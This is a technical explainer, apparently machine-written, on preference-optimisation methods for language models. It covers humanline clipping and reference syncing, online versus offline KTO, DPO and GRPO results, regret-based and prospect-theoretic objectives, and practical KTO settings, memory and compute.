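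This comparison favors the policy largely by assumption, because the perceived probabilities are defined as a distortion of the policy's own. A person who has used a chatbot for a month has some impression of the models that answered in that time, but not of a checkpoint from the middle of a training run. The bound also concerns an estimate of one policy's utility, so it does not show that training on closer data leads to a better policy. Its proof requires weights that sum to one, but they often don't in gambles with both gains and losses. For example, the three weights in the gamble above sum to about 0.86.

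### From biased sampling to clipping

Rejection sampling uses draws from one distribution to produce samples from another. To sample from the policy this way, a program draws a token from the reference model and computes $q$, the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's. It keeps the token if $q$ is at least $MU$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the ratio and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

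Liu and colleagues add the human distortion of probabilities to this test. Almost any complete answer has a tiny probability $p$. If answers with more extreme implied rewards have negligible total probability, the weighting formula reduces to roughly $p^\gamma$, which splits into one factor per token. The test then replaces $U$ with $B=U^{1/\gamma}$, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\gamma$ and 1. Without distortion, a token whose ratio is a tenth of the maximum passes 10% of the time. With $\gamma=0.61$, it passes 25% of the time, so the filter keeps more tokens with low ratios.

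Humanline sampling modifies the procedure for training in two ways. First, it also tests the inverse ratio, because people might have formed their impressions from either the current policy or an earlier one. Second, it keeps rejected tokens in the answer but passes no gradient through them, because deleting them would leave incoherent text.

PPO-style clipping is a limiting case, reached when both parameters of the Beta distribution grow without bound while its mean stays the same. With $M=4$ and an intended cut-off of 0.8, the mean must be 0.2. Parameters of 2 and 8 give a cut-off with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.48, and parameters of 200 and 800 reduce the standard deviation to 0.05. In the limit, the cut-off is exactly 0.8. The same construction for the inverse ratio gives an upper cut-off of 1.2, so only tokens with ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 contribute gradients.

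The theorem covers only the clipped term in PPO and GRPO. The unclipped term still acts on tokens whose ratios have moved in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues see this as a reason to clip the ratios before they enter the loss.

### What the limit leaves out

In the version derived from prospect theory, the first Beta parameter is the exponent $\gamma$, which describes human perception and is at most 1, and the second is 1. With $\gamma=0.61$, the random number has a standard deviation of 0.30, so it does not become a fixed cut-off. The proof obtains clipping by taking both parameters to infinity, which removes $\gamma$, and choosing their ratio to give the desired range. This works for any range, including 0.5 to 3 as well as 0.8 to 1.2. The theorem therefore shows that clipping and biased sampling share a general form, but it does not show that PPO's range resembles human perception.

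Clipping also behaves differently from probability weighting. When the policy and reference model are identical, every ratio is 1, so neither clipping nor the test derived from prospect theory favours any token, but a person with $\gamma=0.61$ would still overweight the extreme outcomes. When the models differ, people overweight the outcomes with the most extreme implied rewards, while clipping stops the gradient for the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

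The derivation also applies the formula to probabilities far below the range of 0.05 to 0.95, for which Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit. They warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. If each token of a 300-token answer lowers its log-probability by 1 nat, the answer's probability is about $10^{-130}$.

### Syncing and clipping

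The practical method is simpler than the theory behind it. One training step of a humanline variant of DPO, KTO or GRPO runs as follows:

1. Calculate each token's log ratio between the policy and the reference model, and clip it to the range from −1.5 to 1.5. This limits the probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48.
2. Put the clipped ratios into the usual loss and calculate the gradient.
3. Every $k$ steps, copy the policy's weights into the reference model.
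4. Update the policy.

Because the copy comes before the update, the reference model is always at least one step behind. With $k=1$, the implied rewards in each batch measure only what the last update changed. If the copy came after the update, the two models would be identical at the start of the next step and every implied reward would be zero.

Suppose an answer has four tokens with log ratios of 0.4, −0.2, 2.6 and −3.0, which sum to −0.2 nats. Clipping to the range [−1.5, 1.5] changes the last two to 1.5 and −1.5, so the sum becomes 0.2. The clipped tokens still count towards the answer's implied reward, and so affect how saturated the loss is, but they produce no gradient. KTO applies the same clipping to the mismatched pairs it uses to estimate its reference point. GRPO clips twice, first to this wide range and then to its own narrower one.

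Liu and colleagues describe the clipping as asymmetric because the two limits can differ, although their default limits are symmetric on a log scale. Methods without a reference model, such as SimPO, cannot have a humanline variant.

A method can limit a token's contribution without stopping its gradient. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has an optional step that clips each token's log ratio to between −0.05 and 0.05 before summing, but then differentiates the unclipped log-probabilities, so a token outside the range still trains the model. Testing clipping with and without the stopped gradient on the same loss would show which effect matters for humanline.

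### Online KTO

Liu and colleagues used an online version of KTO to test whether humanline closes the gap with online training. In each round, the policy generates eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair. Pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.01 are discarded, which removes about 18% of prompts. KTO then trains on the higher-scoring answer as desirable and the lower-scoring one as undesirable. Forming pairs first worked better than labelling answers by whether their scores passed a threshold.

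After about 32 training steps, the updated policy generates the next round of answers and also becomes the new reference model. Liu and colleagues found that sampling at every step was slower and gave worse results. Online DPO uses the same procedure without splitting the pairs. Online GRPO also trains on two answers per prompt. This keeps the amount of data comparable, but comparing scores across a larger group is one of GRPO's strengths.

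The offline data used the same reward model and drew prompts from the same collection. In the main comparison, the offline answers came from a separate copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model Liu and colleagues were about to train. These answers therefore became off-policy only as training changed the policy.

### Results on instruction following

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. Each cell gives the length-controlled rate followed by the raw rate:

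| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40; 14.13 | 22.19; 14.70 | 22.45; 19.47 | 22.79; 18.78 |
| DPO | 18.07; 16.07 | 24.82; 20.18 | 24.96; 22.99 | 26.84; 23.64 |
| GRPO | 15.52; 12.61 | 25.24; 18.11 | 25.05; 18.82 | 26.10; 21.57 |

With the correction for length, humanline closes at least 95% of the gap between offline and online training for all three losses, and its improvement over plain offline training is statistically significant for each. The standard error of a humanline DPO score is about 1.4 points, so the evidence that humanline matches online training is convincing only to within a few points.

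The match is less complete in the raw rates, where humanline closes 89% of the gap for GRPO, 59% for DPO and only 11% for KTO. Humanline made KTO's average answer 15% shorter, which raises its length-corrected rate. Correcting for length is reasonable because judges tend to favour long answers, but the claim that offline KTO can match online KTO depends on that correction.

KTO's small raw gain may be specific to this dataset. When Liu and colleagues used offline answers from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, humanline raised KTO from 18.10 to 22.18 with the length correction and from 15.28 to 20.30 without it. Answers became longer this time. With the length correction, DPO rose from 18.63 to 26.26 and GRPO from 12.64 to 24.24. These runs are better evidence that humanline can use data from elsewhere, because a model from a different family wrote the answers.

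A larger model, Gemma2-27B-Instruct, shows how much the source still matters. Liu and colleagues trained it with DPO on answers from each of the two smaller models:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.90 | 35.45 |
| Offline, Llama3-8B answers | 48.59 | 32.36 |
| Offline with humanline, Llama3-8B answers | 56.27 | 44.49 |
| Offline, Gemma2-9B answers | 56.58 | 45.17 |
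| Offline with humanline, Gemma2-9B answers | 67.45 | 61.37 |
| Online | 66.49 | 74.22 |

Switching to Gemma's answers helped plain DPO as much as humanline helped DPO on Llama's answers. Only the two changes together matched online training, although the raw win rate was still 13 points lower.

### Mathematics and speed

Answers to mathematics problems can be verified without a reward model or human judgment. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, basing the reward mainly on whether the answer was correct and partly on its format. The online version sampled new answers at every step. The other version sampled 64 times as much data once every 64 steps, so the total amount was the same, but the answers became increasingly outdated until the next sampling.

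Plain GRPO did significantly worse with infrequent sampling. Humanline GRPO caught up with the online version's rewards within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both solved 59.3% (±1.9 points) of the MATH500 test problems. Syncing at every step made the rewards collapse in this setting, but syncing every 12 to 24 steps was stable, though slower.

This result shows that humanline tolerates old answers from the same model, but it doesn't test answers from a different source. Liu and colleagues suggest that perceptual biases might help even here because people express reasoning in language. But a program that checks the final number has no such biases, so a more ordinary explanation seems more likely.

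In the instruction-following experiments, on four H100 processors, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. Humanline's copying made offline training take almost twice as long, but it was still more than six times faster than online training. Large systems often overlap generation with training, but these online runs did not, so humanline's advantage over a well-engineered online system would be smaller.

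### Which change does the work

Liu and colleagues removed each change in turn. Without syncing, performance fell to the level of ordinary offline training. Syncing alone improved performance a great deal but did not bring it to the online level, so clipping was also necessary, though it contributed less. For instruction following, syncing every four steps worked as well as syncing every step, but syncing less often reduced performance.

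This is awkward for the perceptual explanation, because the detailed derivation from probability weighting leads to clipping, while syncing has a much looser justification. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by arguing that the standard for judging a model changes as the model improves. This argument concerns the reference point, which is part of prospect theory's value function, not its probability weighting.

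The clipping results don't identify a human parameter either. Five clipping ranges gave length-controlled win rates between 22.55 and 24.82 for DPO, mostly within one standard error of the best. Humanline sampling, which is closer to the theory, did about as well as clipping but was less stable. A sharper test would run humanline sampling with $\gamma=0.61$, with no distortion, and with the distortion reversed. If all three performed alike, the benefit would have little to do with human perception.

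Because syncing the reference model matters, it may account for part of the advantage of online over offline training. The online runs of DPO and KTO refreshed the reference model every round, while the offline runs kept it frozen, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of syncing from that of fresh data.

Liu and colleagues tried an earlier style of syncing, which copies the weights after the update, on offline data and found it much worse than humanline. They report copying the weights every 1,024 steps in this version but at every step in humanline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of copying and updating. One pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes about 313 steps, so it is unclear how often, if ever, this version synced.

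### Explanations without psychology

Syncing the reference model with the policy can help because it resets the implied rewards to near zero. When the reference model is frozen and the policy moves away from it, KTO's and DPO's gradients shrink on examples that training has already moved in the right direction. With $\beta=0.25$, as in these KTO experiments, an answer 2 nats above the reference point still has 94% of the maximum gradient factor, so frequent syncing makes KTO's curve almost linear over the range it uses. It also leaves nothing to keep the policy near its starting point. These two effects may explain why frequent syncing is both effective and unstable.

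For GRPO, the corresponding problem is unnecessary clipping. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) trains agents to use websites, with answers generated by a model several updates behind the one being trained. The probability ratio between the two models then reflects both the age of the data and the size of the latest update. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 under the old policy that generated it, and later updates raised that to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, so PPO's usual limit of 1.2 stops any further increase, even if the last update barely changed the token's probability. Measured against a recent policy, the ratio is close to 1 and learning continues. *AsyncWebRL* reports that stale data alone caused clipping at many tokens and slowed training substantially. It uses decoupled PPO, which separates the correction for old data from the limit on each update.

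Humanline syncing has a similar effect because it compares the policy with a recent version of itself, even when the data are old. It does not separately correct for the data's age. This explanation fits the MATH500 result well and requires no assumption about human perception.

Liu and colleagues summarise further explanations for the online-offline gap from reinforcement learning theory, which they regard as complementary to their own. Song and colleagues argue that online data covers the possible answers better. In another paper, Yunhao Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to online training's emphasis on generating good answers over telling good ones from bad. Swamy and colleagues argue that online methods search a simpler space of policies.

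Humanline's success on fixed data suggests that continually expanding coverage isn't always necessary, but its failures fit the coverage explanation. Liu and colleagues sorted the offline answers by their average log-probability per token under the initial model. Training on the lowest quarter, with averages from −1.03 to −0.36 nats, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The upper limit of that quarter corresponds to a typical token probability of 70%, so the useful offline answers were those to which the initial model already gave a fairly high probability. They attribute the poor results to more frequent clipping, which wastes data. On either explanation, humanline makes better use of answers close to what the policy would write, and it can't make every fixed dataset equivalent to online sampling.

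### GLM-5 and humanline

Liu and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and the performance results above all come from their own experiments. A possible case of wider use is GLM-5, a Chinese model known for its coding ability. Ethayarajh says in *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, that GLM-5 combined online and humanline alignment by training on data from a slightly older version of itself.

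The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a related technique. Its developers train the model on coding and search tasks while separate processors keep generating new attempts, so the model may change several times during one long attempt. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when it was generated. As in humanline clipping, a token whose ratio is too high or too low contributes nothing to the gradient, even when its probability has moved in the wrong direction.

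Humanline and GLM-5 compute the ratio differently, though. Humanline compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, regardless of which model generated the data. GLM-5 compares the policy with the model that generated the token, so tokens from old data can still fall out of range, and its developers discard attempts that are too old. They say this design avoids storing many past versions of the model and prevents instability when the policy has moved too far. They also liken it to IcePop, another masking method. GLM-5 is evidence that two-sided masking is practical for large-scale training, but it doesn't test syncing, the change that produced most of humanline's gain.

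## Losses built on other models of human choice

Researchers have also built training objectives on accounts of human choice other than prospect theory. Some of these accounts describe the person who gives the feedback, and others describe what the trained system should pursue.

### Regret instead of reward

In work on robots and games, people usually compare two short segments of behaviour. The standard assumption is that they prefer the segment that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $A$ is

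$$\text{regret}(A)=V^*(\text{start})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(\text{end})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total future reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from a given position. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then $\sigma\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big)$.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, which is 5 steps away:

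| Segment | Reward collected | $V^*$ at the start | $V^*$ at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

Both segments collect the same reward, so a model based on reward predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the van that is getting closer.

The two models also treat luck differently. Take a choice between a safe action worth nothing and a gamble with even chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is slightly better on average. People who judged only by reward, without error, would rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, which makes the gamble worse on average, so one could never tell from their preferences which action to take. When outcomes are random, regret depends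 on an action's expected result, so people who judged by regret would prefer the gamble with a prize of 11 even when it lost. This is a demanding assumption, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

To test the regret model, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 who understood it well enough. The average loss in predicting these preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made, so the regret model described the preferences slightly better. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, and the regret model had a clearer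 advantage with less data.

For ordinary chatbot comparisons, the two models are the same. Two complete answers to one prompt have the same starting point and no further reward to come, so $V^*$ cancels and only the difference in reward remains. Regret could matter in longer conversations. For example, an assistant that first asks what work someone enjoys has given no career advice yet, but it may be better able to give it later.

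### Contrastive Preference Learning

Calculating regret directly requires knowing the best possible behaviour, which is what training is supposed to find. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this circularity with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying varied as well as for scoring well. In that setting, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

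$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s),$$

where $A^*$ is the negative of the regret for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference for variety. Replacing regret with log-probabilities gives the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+|s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-|s_t^-)\Big)\Big].$$

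The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected segments, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Suppose $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and those in the rejected segment 0.3 and 0.5. The products are 0.72 and 0.15, so the predicted probability of the observed preference is $0.72/0.87$, or 83%. Training increases this probability without using a reward model or sampling new behaviour from the policy.

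Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method, in which each segment is a single action from the same starting point. They derive the DPO loss by assuming that people's preferences depend on regret, whereas Rafailov and colleagues derived it by assuming that preferences depend on reward. Since both assumptions lead to the same loss, DPO's success isn't evidence for one over the other.

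With limited data, many policies minimise the CPL loss equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's term by a number below 1 to favour policies that stay close to the data. This gives rejected behaviour less influence than preferred behaviour, the reverse of loss aversion.

The experiments compared CPL with P-IQL, which learns a reward model and then applies offline reinforcement learning, on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With object positions as input and each segment used in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With images as input, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. However, a trained agent generated the preferences from estimated regret, so the data matched CPL's assumption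 about human preferences by construction.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 human preferences on simulated walking and hopping. The Preference Transformer also learns a reward model first, and higher scores are better:

| Task and data | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100 preferences | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, 500 preferences | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, 100 preferences | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
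| Hopper, 500 preferences | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did badly in the second row because one person labelled that data using rules planned in advance, and those labels may not follow regret. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much a loss's performance can depend on its model of the rater.

Choosing the wrong model is not always harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people's preferences follow regret but developers fit a reward to them anyway. The developers then learn the optimal advantage function, $A^*$, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using $A^*$ as a reward preserves the optimal policy.

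KTO's reference point is an estimate of the policy's average reward, while regret's is the best answer available, so under regret no answer can count as a gain. CPL trains only on comparisons, so its results do not show which reference point better explains a thumbs-up on a single answer.

### A biased rater or a biased objective

The regret model explains how a rater's preferences arise, and the policy then optimises for whatever the rater wanted. A behavioural model can also be part of the objective, in which case the policy itself optimises for distorted values. The same feedback can therefore lead to opposite behaviour, depending on whether the model describes the rater or defines the objective.

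Suppose a cautious style of answering leaves users as well off as before, while a bold style leaves 60% of them better off by 1 unit and 40% worse off by 1 unit. The bold style's average benefit is $0.6-0.4=0.2$. If users feel losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains, the bold style's average felt value is $0.6-0.4\times2.25=-0.3$.

- If the loss aversion is an error in the ratings, the developer should fit a rater model that includes the factor of 2.25, recover the underlying benefits, and train for their average. The policy becomes bold.
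- If felt value is the goal, the developer should train for felt value directly. The policy becomes cautious.

KTO puts its curve in the objective and does not model how the rater chose the label. DPO's log-sigmoid began as a model of the rater. Liu and colleagues describe DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO alike as encoding human utility, which obscures this distinction, because the same curve can describe either how people report their preferences or what is good for them.

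### Maximising a prospect-theoretic objective

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, place the whole of the 1992 theory in the objective, including probability weighting. Instead of the average total reward $X$, their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{C}(X)=\int_0^\infty w_+\big(P(u^+(X)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w_-\big(P(u^-(X)>z)\big)\,dz.$$

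Here $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the subjective sizes of gains and losses, and $w_+$ and $w_-$ distort their cumulative probabilities. If these functions leave amounts and probabilities unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary average.

Lepel and Barakat's main theorem shows how to train for this objective. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of a run's actions by the run's total reward. They replace the total reward with a number that depends on where that total falls among the totals of other runs, which they estimate by sorting a batch of results.

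Probability weighting can make a random policy better than any fixed choice. Suppose a bet offers an even chance of winning or losing \$100, and is valued using Tversky and Kahneman's median probability weights but no loss aversion or curvature. Always refusing is worth 0, and always accepting is worth −3.3. Accepting at random one time in ten is worth +2.0, because the small chance of winning gets more extra weight than the equally small chance of losing. A policy may also need to track the reward it has collected so far, because that determines whether the next reward counts as a gain or a loss.

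Lepel and Barakat assume that the developer already knows the utility and weighting functions, perhaps from surveys or behavioural studies, and leave inferring them from feedback to future work. Their policy acts on behalf of people with known attitudes to risk, without correcting those attitudes.

### Loss aversion in GRPO

A language-model method from 2026 adopts a simpler version of this idea. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, train models to obey several instructions at once, such as a word limit and a required closing phrase. A program checks each instruction, and the reward is the share that the answer satisfies. One part of their method passes GRPO's advantage $A$ through the function

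$$\tilde A=\begin{cases}1.25\tanh(0.8A)&\text{if }A\ge0\\2\tanh(0.8A)&\text{if }A<0.\end{cases}$$

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is a stretched and shifted logistic curve, so this function resembles KTO's, but it has a kink at the reference point. Losses count 1.6 times as much as gains.

The function also limits extreme advantages. If seven of eight answers satisfy four of five instructions and the last satisfies all five, GRPO gives the last an advantage of about 2.6, even though it is only slightly better. The function reduces this to 1.2. If the last answer instead satisfied only three, its advantage would go from −2.6 to −1.9.

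The table shows the percentage of prompts for which a model satisfied every instruction, first with plain GRPO and then with this function as the only change:

| Model and answers per group | IFEval | Custom test | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 8 | 62.4; 65.8 | 29.0; 30.6 | 53.2; 56.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8 | 58.5; 61.3 | 24.8; 23.6 | 58.9; 57.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 58.2; 56.6 | 28.6; 29.9 | 53.5; 55.7 |
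| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 55.0; 58.2 | 21.6; 22.0 | 60.5; 61.6 |

Scores rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the average gain across all twelve was 1.2 points. The function changes both the bound and the balance between gains and losses, so these comparisons do not show whether loss aversion itself helped. A program supplied the rewards, so any benefit came from an improved update, not from a rater's psychology.

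### Worst cases and thresholds

Other objectives drop the reference point and focus on bad outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR) for rewards, which is the average over the worst fraction of results. Suppose one model earns a reward of 1 on nine answers out of ten and −5 on the tenth, while another always earns 0.3. The first has a higher average (0.4 against 0.3), but its CVaR for the worst tenth is −5, while the second's is 0.3. Lepel and Barakat note that CVaR is a special case of their objective, with a weighting function that jumps.

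*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to RLHF to reduce rare but serious toxic or negative output. The paper reports that, in tests with GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the method gave better results than ordinary RLHF across all prompts and produced cautious output on toxic ones. Both models are old and small by current standards. The method assumes that the worst answers matter most, which is a judgement about deployment and doesn't require a theory of how people rate answers.

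The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" to describe how people accept whatever is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) assumes that people maximise one goal and only require the others to reach a threshold. Its method, SITAlign, applies this rule while the model generates text, so it isn't a training loss. With helpfulness as the goal and a threshold for harmlessness, SITAlign beat an earlier multi-objective method by 22.3% in win-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. This result supports using thresholds to specify a task, but it isn't evidence that users satisfice.

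### Raters who make systematic errors

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what a learner can infer from people whose errors follow a pattern. They simulated people who were shortsighted, optimistic, loss-averse or biased in other ways, and had a program infer each person's reward function from their actions. They used simulated people because a real person's reward function is unknown, so the inference could not be checked against it.

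If the program treated a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes, its conclusions about the person's goals could be worse than its initial guess. If it knew the bias, most biases made those goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals, the program began with 1.386 nats of uncertainty. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved similarly whatever their goals, and watching them removed only 0.004 nats. Drivers who planned 3 steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed, and watching them removed 0.696 nats.

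In the small random environments, every kind of bias was more informative than rationality at some strength, except prospect-theoretic bias, the distortion of gains and losses, which never was. Chan and colleagues also found that identifying the right kind of bias often helped even when the estimate of its strength was wrong. They analyzed demonstrations rather than ratings and did not provide a method ready for language models.

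### Correcting or reproducing the bias

These results bear on the objection that prospect-theoretic losses reproduce human biases when they should correct them. Copying raters' errors does cause problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify raters' biases, including a preference for long or flattering answers.

The usual argument for modeling human choice is that feedback can't be interpreted without a model of the person who gave it. Knox and colleagues point out that a loss for learning rewards must specify how likely each preference is under a given reward. A developer who ignores bias is therefore still assuming a model of the person, and simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that this model can be a bad one.

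The reply is convincing about how to interpret feedback, but it does not justify putting the bias in the objective. The objective should also treat different parts of prospect theory differently. If someone feels a bad answer more strongly than a good one, that stronger feeling arguably makes them worse off, so loss aversion may belong in the objective. Overweighting a 1% risk looks more like a mistake, and a medical assistant that did the same would serve patients badly.

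KTO's value function does not correct errors in the labels. Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 60% of candid answers of equal quality. A loss that corrected for this bias could model the probability of approval as $\sigma(q+b)$ for flattering answers and $\sigma(q)$ for candid ones, where $q$ is quality. The fitted bias $b$ would be about 0.98, and the policy would train on $q$ alone. Under KTO, the flattering answers keep their larger share of good labels, whatever the shape of the value function.

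Such a correction requires evidence that the two sets of answers are equally good, and ratings alone can't provide it. A developer also can't tell from ratings alone whether the bold style of answering has an average felt value of −0.3 because users are loss-averse or because its failures really are 2.25 times as harmful as its successes are helpful. Both cases require outside evidence, such as expert assessments or users' later outcomes.

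Another option is to change how people give feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes influencing raters so that their preferences fit the model the learning algorithm assumes. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to be shortsighted when they demonstrate a task, because their behaviour would then reveal more about their goals.

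## Settings, cost and uses of KTO

A developer using KTO must set the learning rate, batch size, $\beta$ and the two label weights, and fit the training run into the available memory.

### Recommended settings

The learning rate, which scales every update to the model's parameters, is the most important setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. DPO's default is $5\times10^{-7}$, and for KTO they recommend starting at $5\times10^{-6}$ with the AdamW optimiser. They explain that KTO needs larger steps because its rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to be much smaller than DPO's. Their main experiments used DPO's default rate, so the results may understate KTO's performance.

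They used an effective batch size of 32 and recommend between 8 and 128, with at least two examples in each microbatch.

The best $\beta$ depends on the model and its earlier training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have been through SFT, and 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller models trained with KTO without SFT first. Their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr-SFT partly support the lower range. With $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the model scored 54.0, 53.5 and 45.0 on GSM8K, but 49.8, 52.6 and 51.8 on BBH.

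They also searched for good settings on two newer models, training on UltraFeedback with both label weights at 1. The best learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$ in every case:

| Model and training | $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, SFT then KTO | 0.05 | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| Llama-3 8B, KTO only | 0.10 | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, SFT then KTO | 0.10 | 13.01 | 32.39 | 61.11 |
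| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, KTO only | 0.50 | 16.63 | 20.41 | 60.35 |

Skipping SFT made little difference to Llama. With Qwen, it raised the win rate by 3.6 points and lowered the BBH score by 12, although the change in $\beta$ could explain some of this. The Qwen model had already been instruction-trained before the experiment, so "KTO only" means no further SFT. The table is useful for choosing settings, but it doesn't include scores for the untrained models, so it can't show how much KTO improved either model.

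### Defaults and warnings in TRL

The KTO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library has a default learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the paper's recommendation, and a default $\beta$ of 0.1. Hugging Face warns that each $\beta$ has a maximum learning rate beyond which performance degrades. At $\beta=0.1$, the maximum is about $10^{-6}$ for most models, and a lower $\beta$ requires a lower rate. A likely reason is that the gradient shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is low, so an overly large step can easily be repeated.

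The table's Llama-3 settings are inconsistent with this advice at both $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, where the learning rate is $5\times10^{-6}$. Hugging Face gives no measurements to support its limit, and the paper's search covered only two models. Trying $5\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ is an easy way to resolve the disagreement for a particular model. Hugging Face advises against going outside that range even with a small dataset, and suggests more passes over the data instead.

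Some of the trainer's other defaults can cause trouble:

- The trainer reads examples in a fixed order, because it prepares each mismatched pair from neighbouring examples. In a file sorted by topic, a bread recipe would meet a request for a different bread recipe, so developers should shuffle the data first.
- It cuts off sequences after 1,024 tokens, prompt included. A user may have disliked an answer because of its last paragraph, which the model would then never see.
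- It accepts data with only good or only bad answers, and some users have reported success with each. For bad answers alone, Hugging Face recommends a conservative learning rate.

### Memory

In a common setup for training all of a model's parameters, AdamW needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen model needs only about 2. For models with 8 billion parameters, this gives the following rough totals, before counting the memory for processing text:

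| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO without a reference model | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| KTO or DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| PPO | Policy and critic | Reference and reward models | 288 GB |

The PPO figure is for four models of the same size, and a smaller critic would reduce it considerably. KTO's saving over PPO comes mostly from having no critic to train, and DPO has the same advantage.

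Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO also needs less memory than DPO, because a batch of $m$ labelled answers contains half as much text as a batch of $m$ preference pairs. They report no measurements, and the argument fails when memory is tightest, because DPO can run on a single pair, which is two answers, and KTO also needs at least two. Hugging Face recommends at least four answers per device for KTO, which need as much memory as two pairs.

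Developers can save the memory used by the reference model without changing the loss. TRL can calculate the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training, then remove that model from memory. Another option is to train adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, while the original model stays frozen. A third is Liger Kernel, a set of optimised routines that Hugging Face says cuts memory use by 60%, but TRL's KTO trainer does not allow it to be combined with either of the other options.

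### Compute

KTO takes more compute than DPO because it also processes mismatched pairs. Suppose that running a model forward over one answer takes one unit of compute, and that calculating the gradients takes two more, a common rule of thumb. For one preference pair, DPO uses six units on the policy and two on the reference model. KTO uses the same eight units on those two answers as separate examples, plus four units to run both models forward over two mismatched pairs. The total is 12 units, 50% more than DPO.

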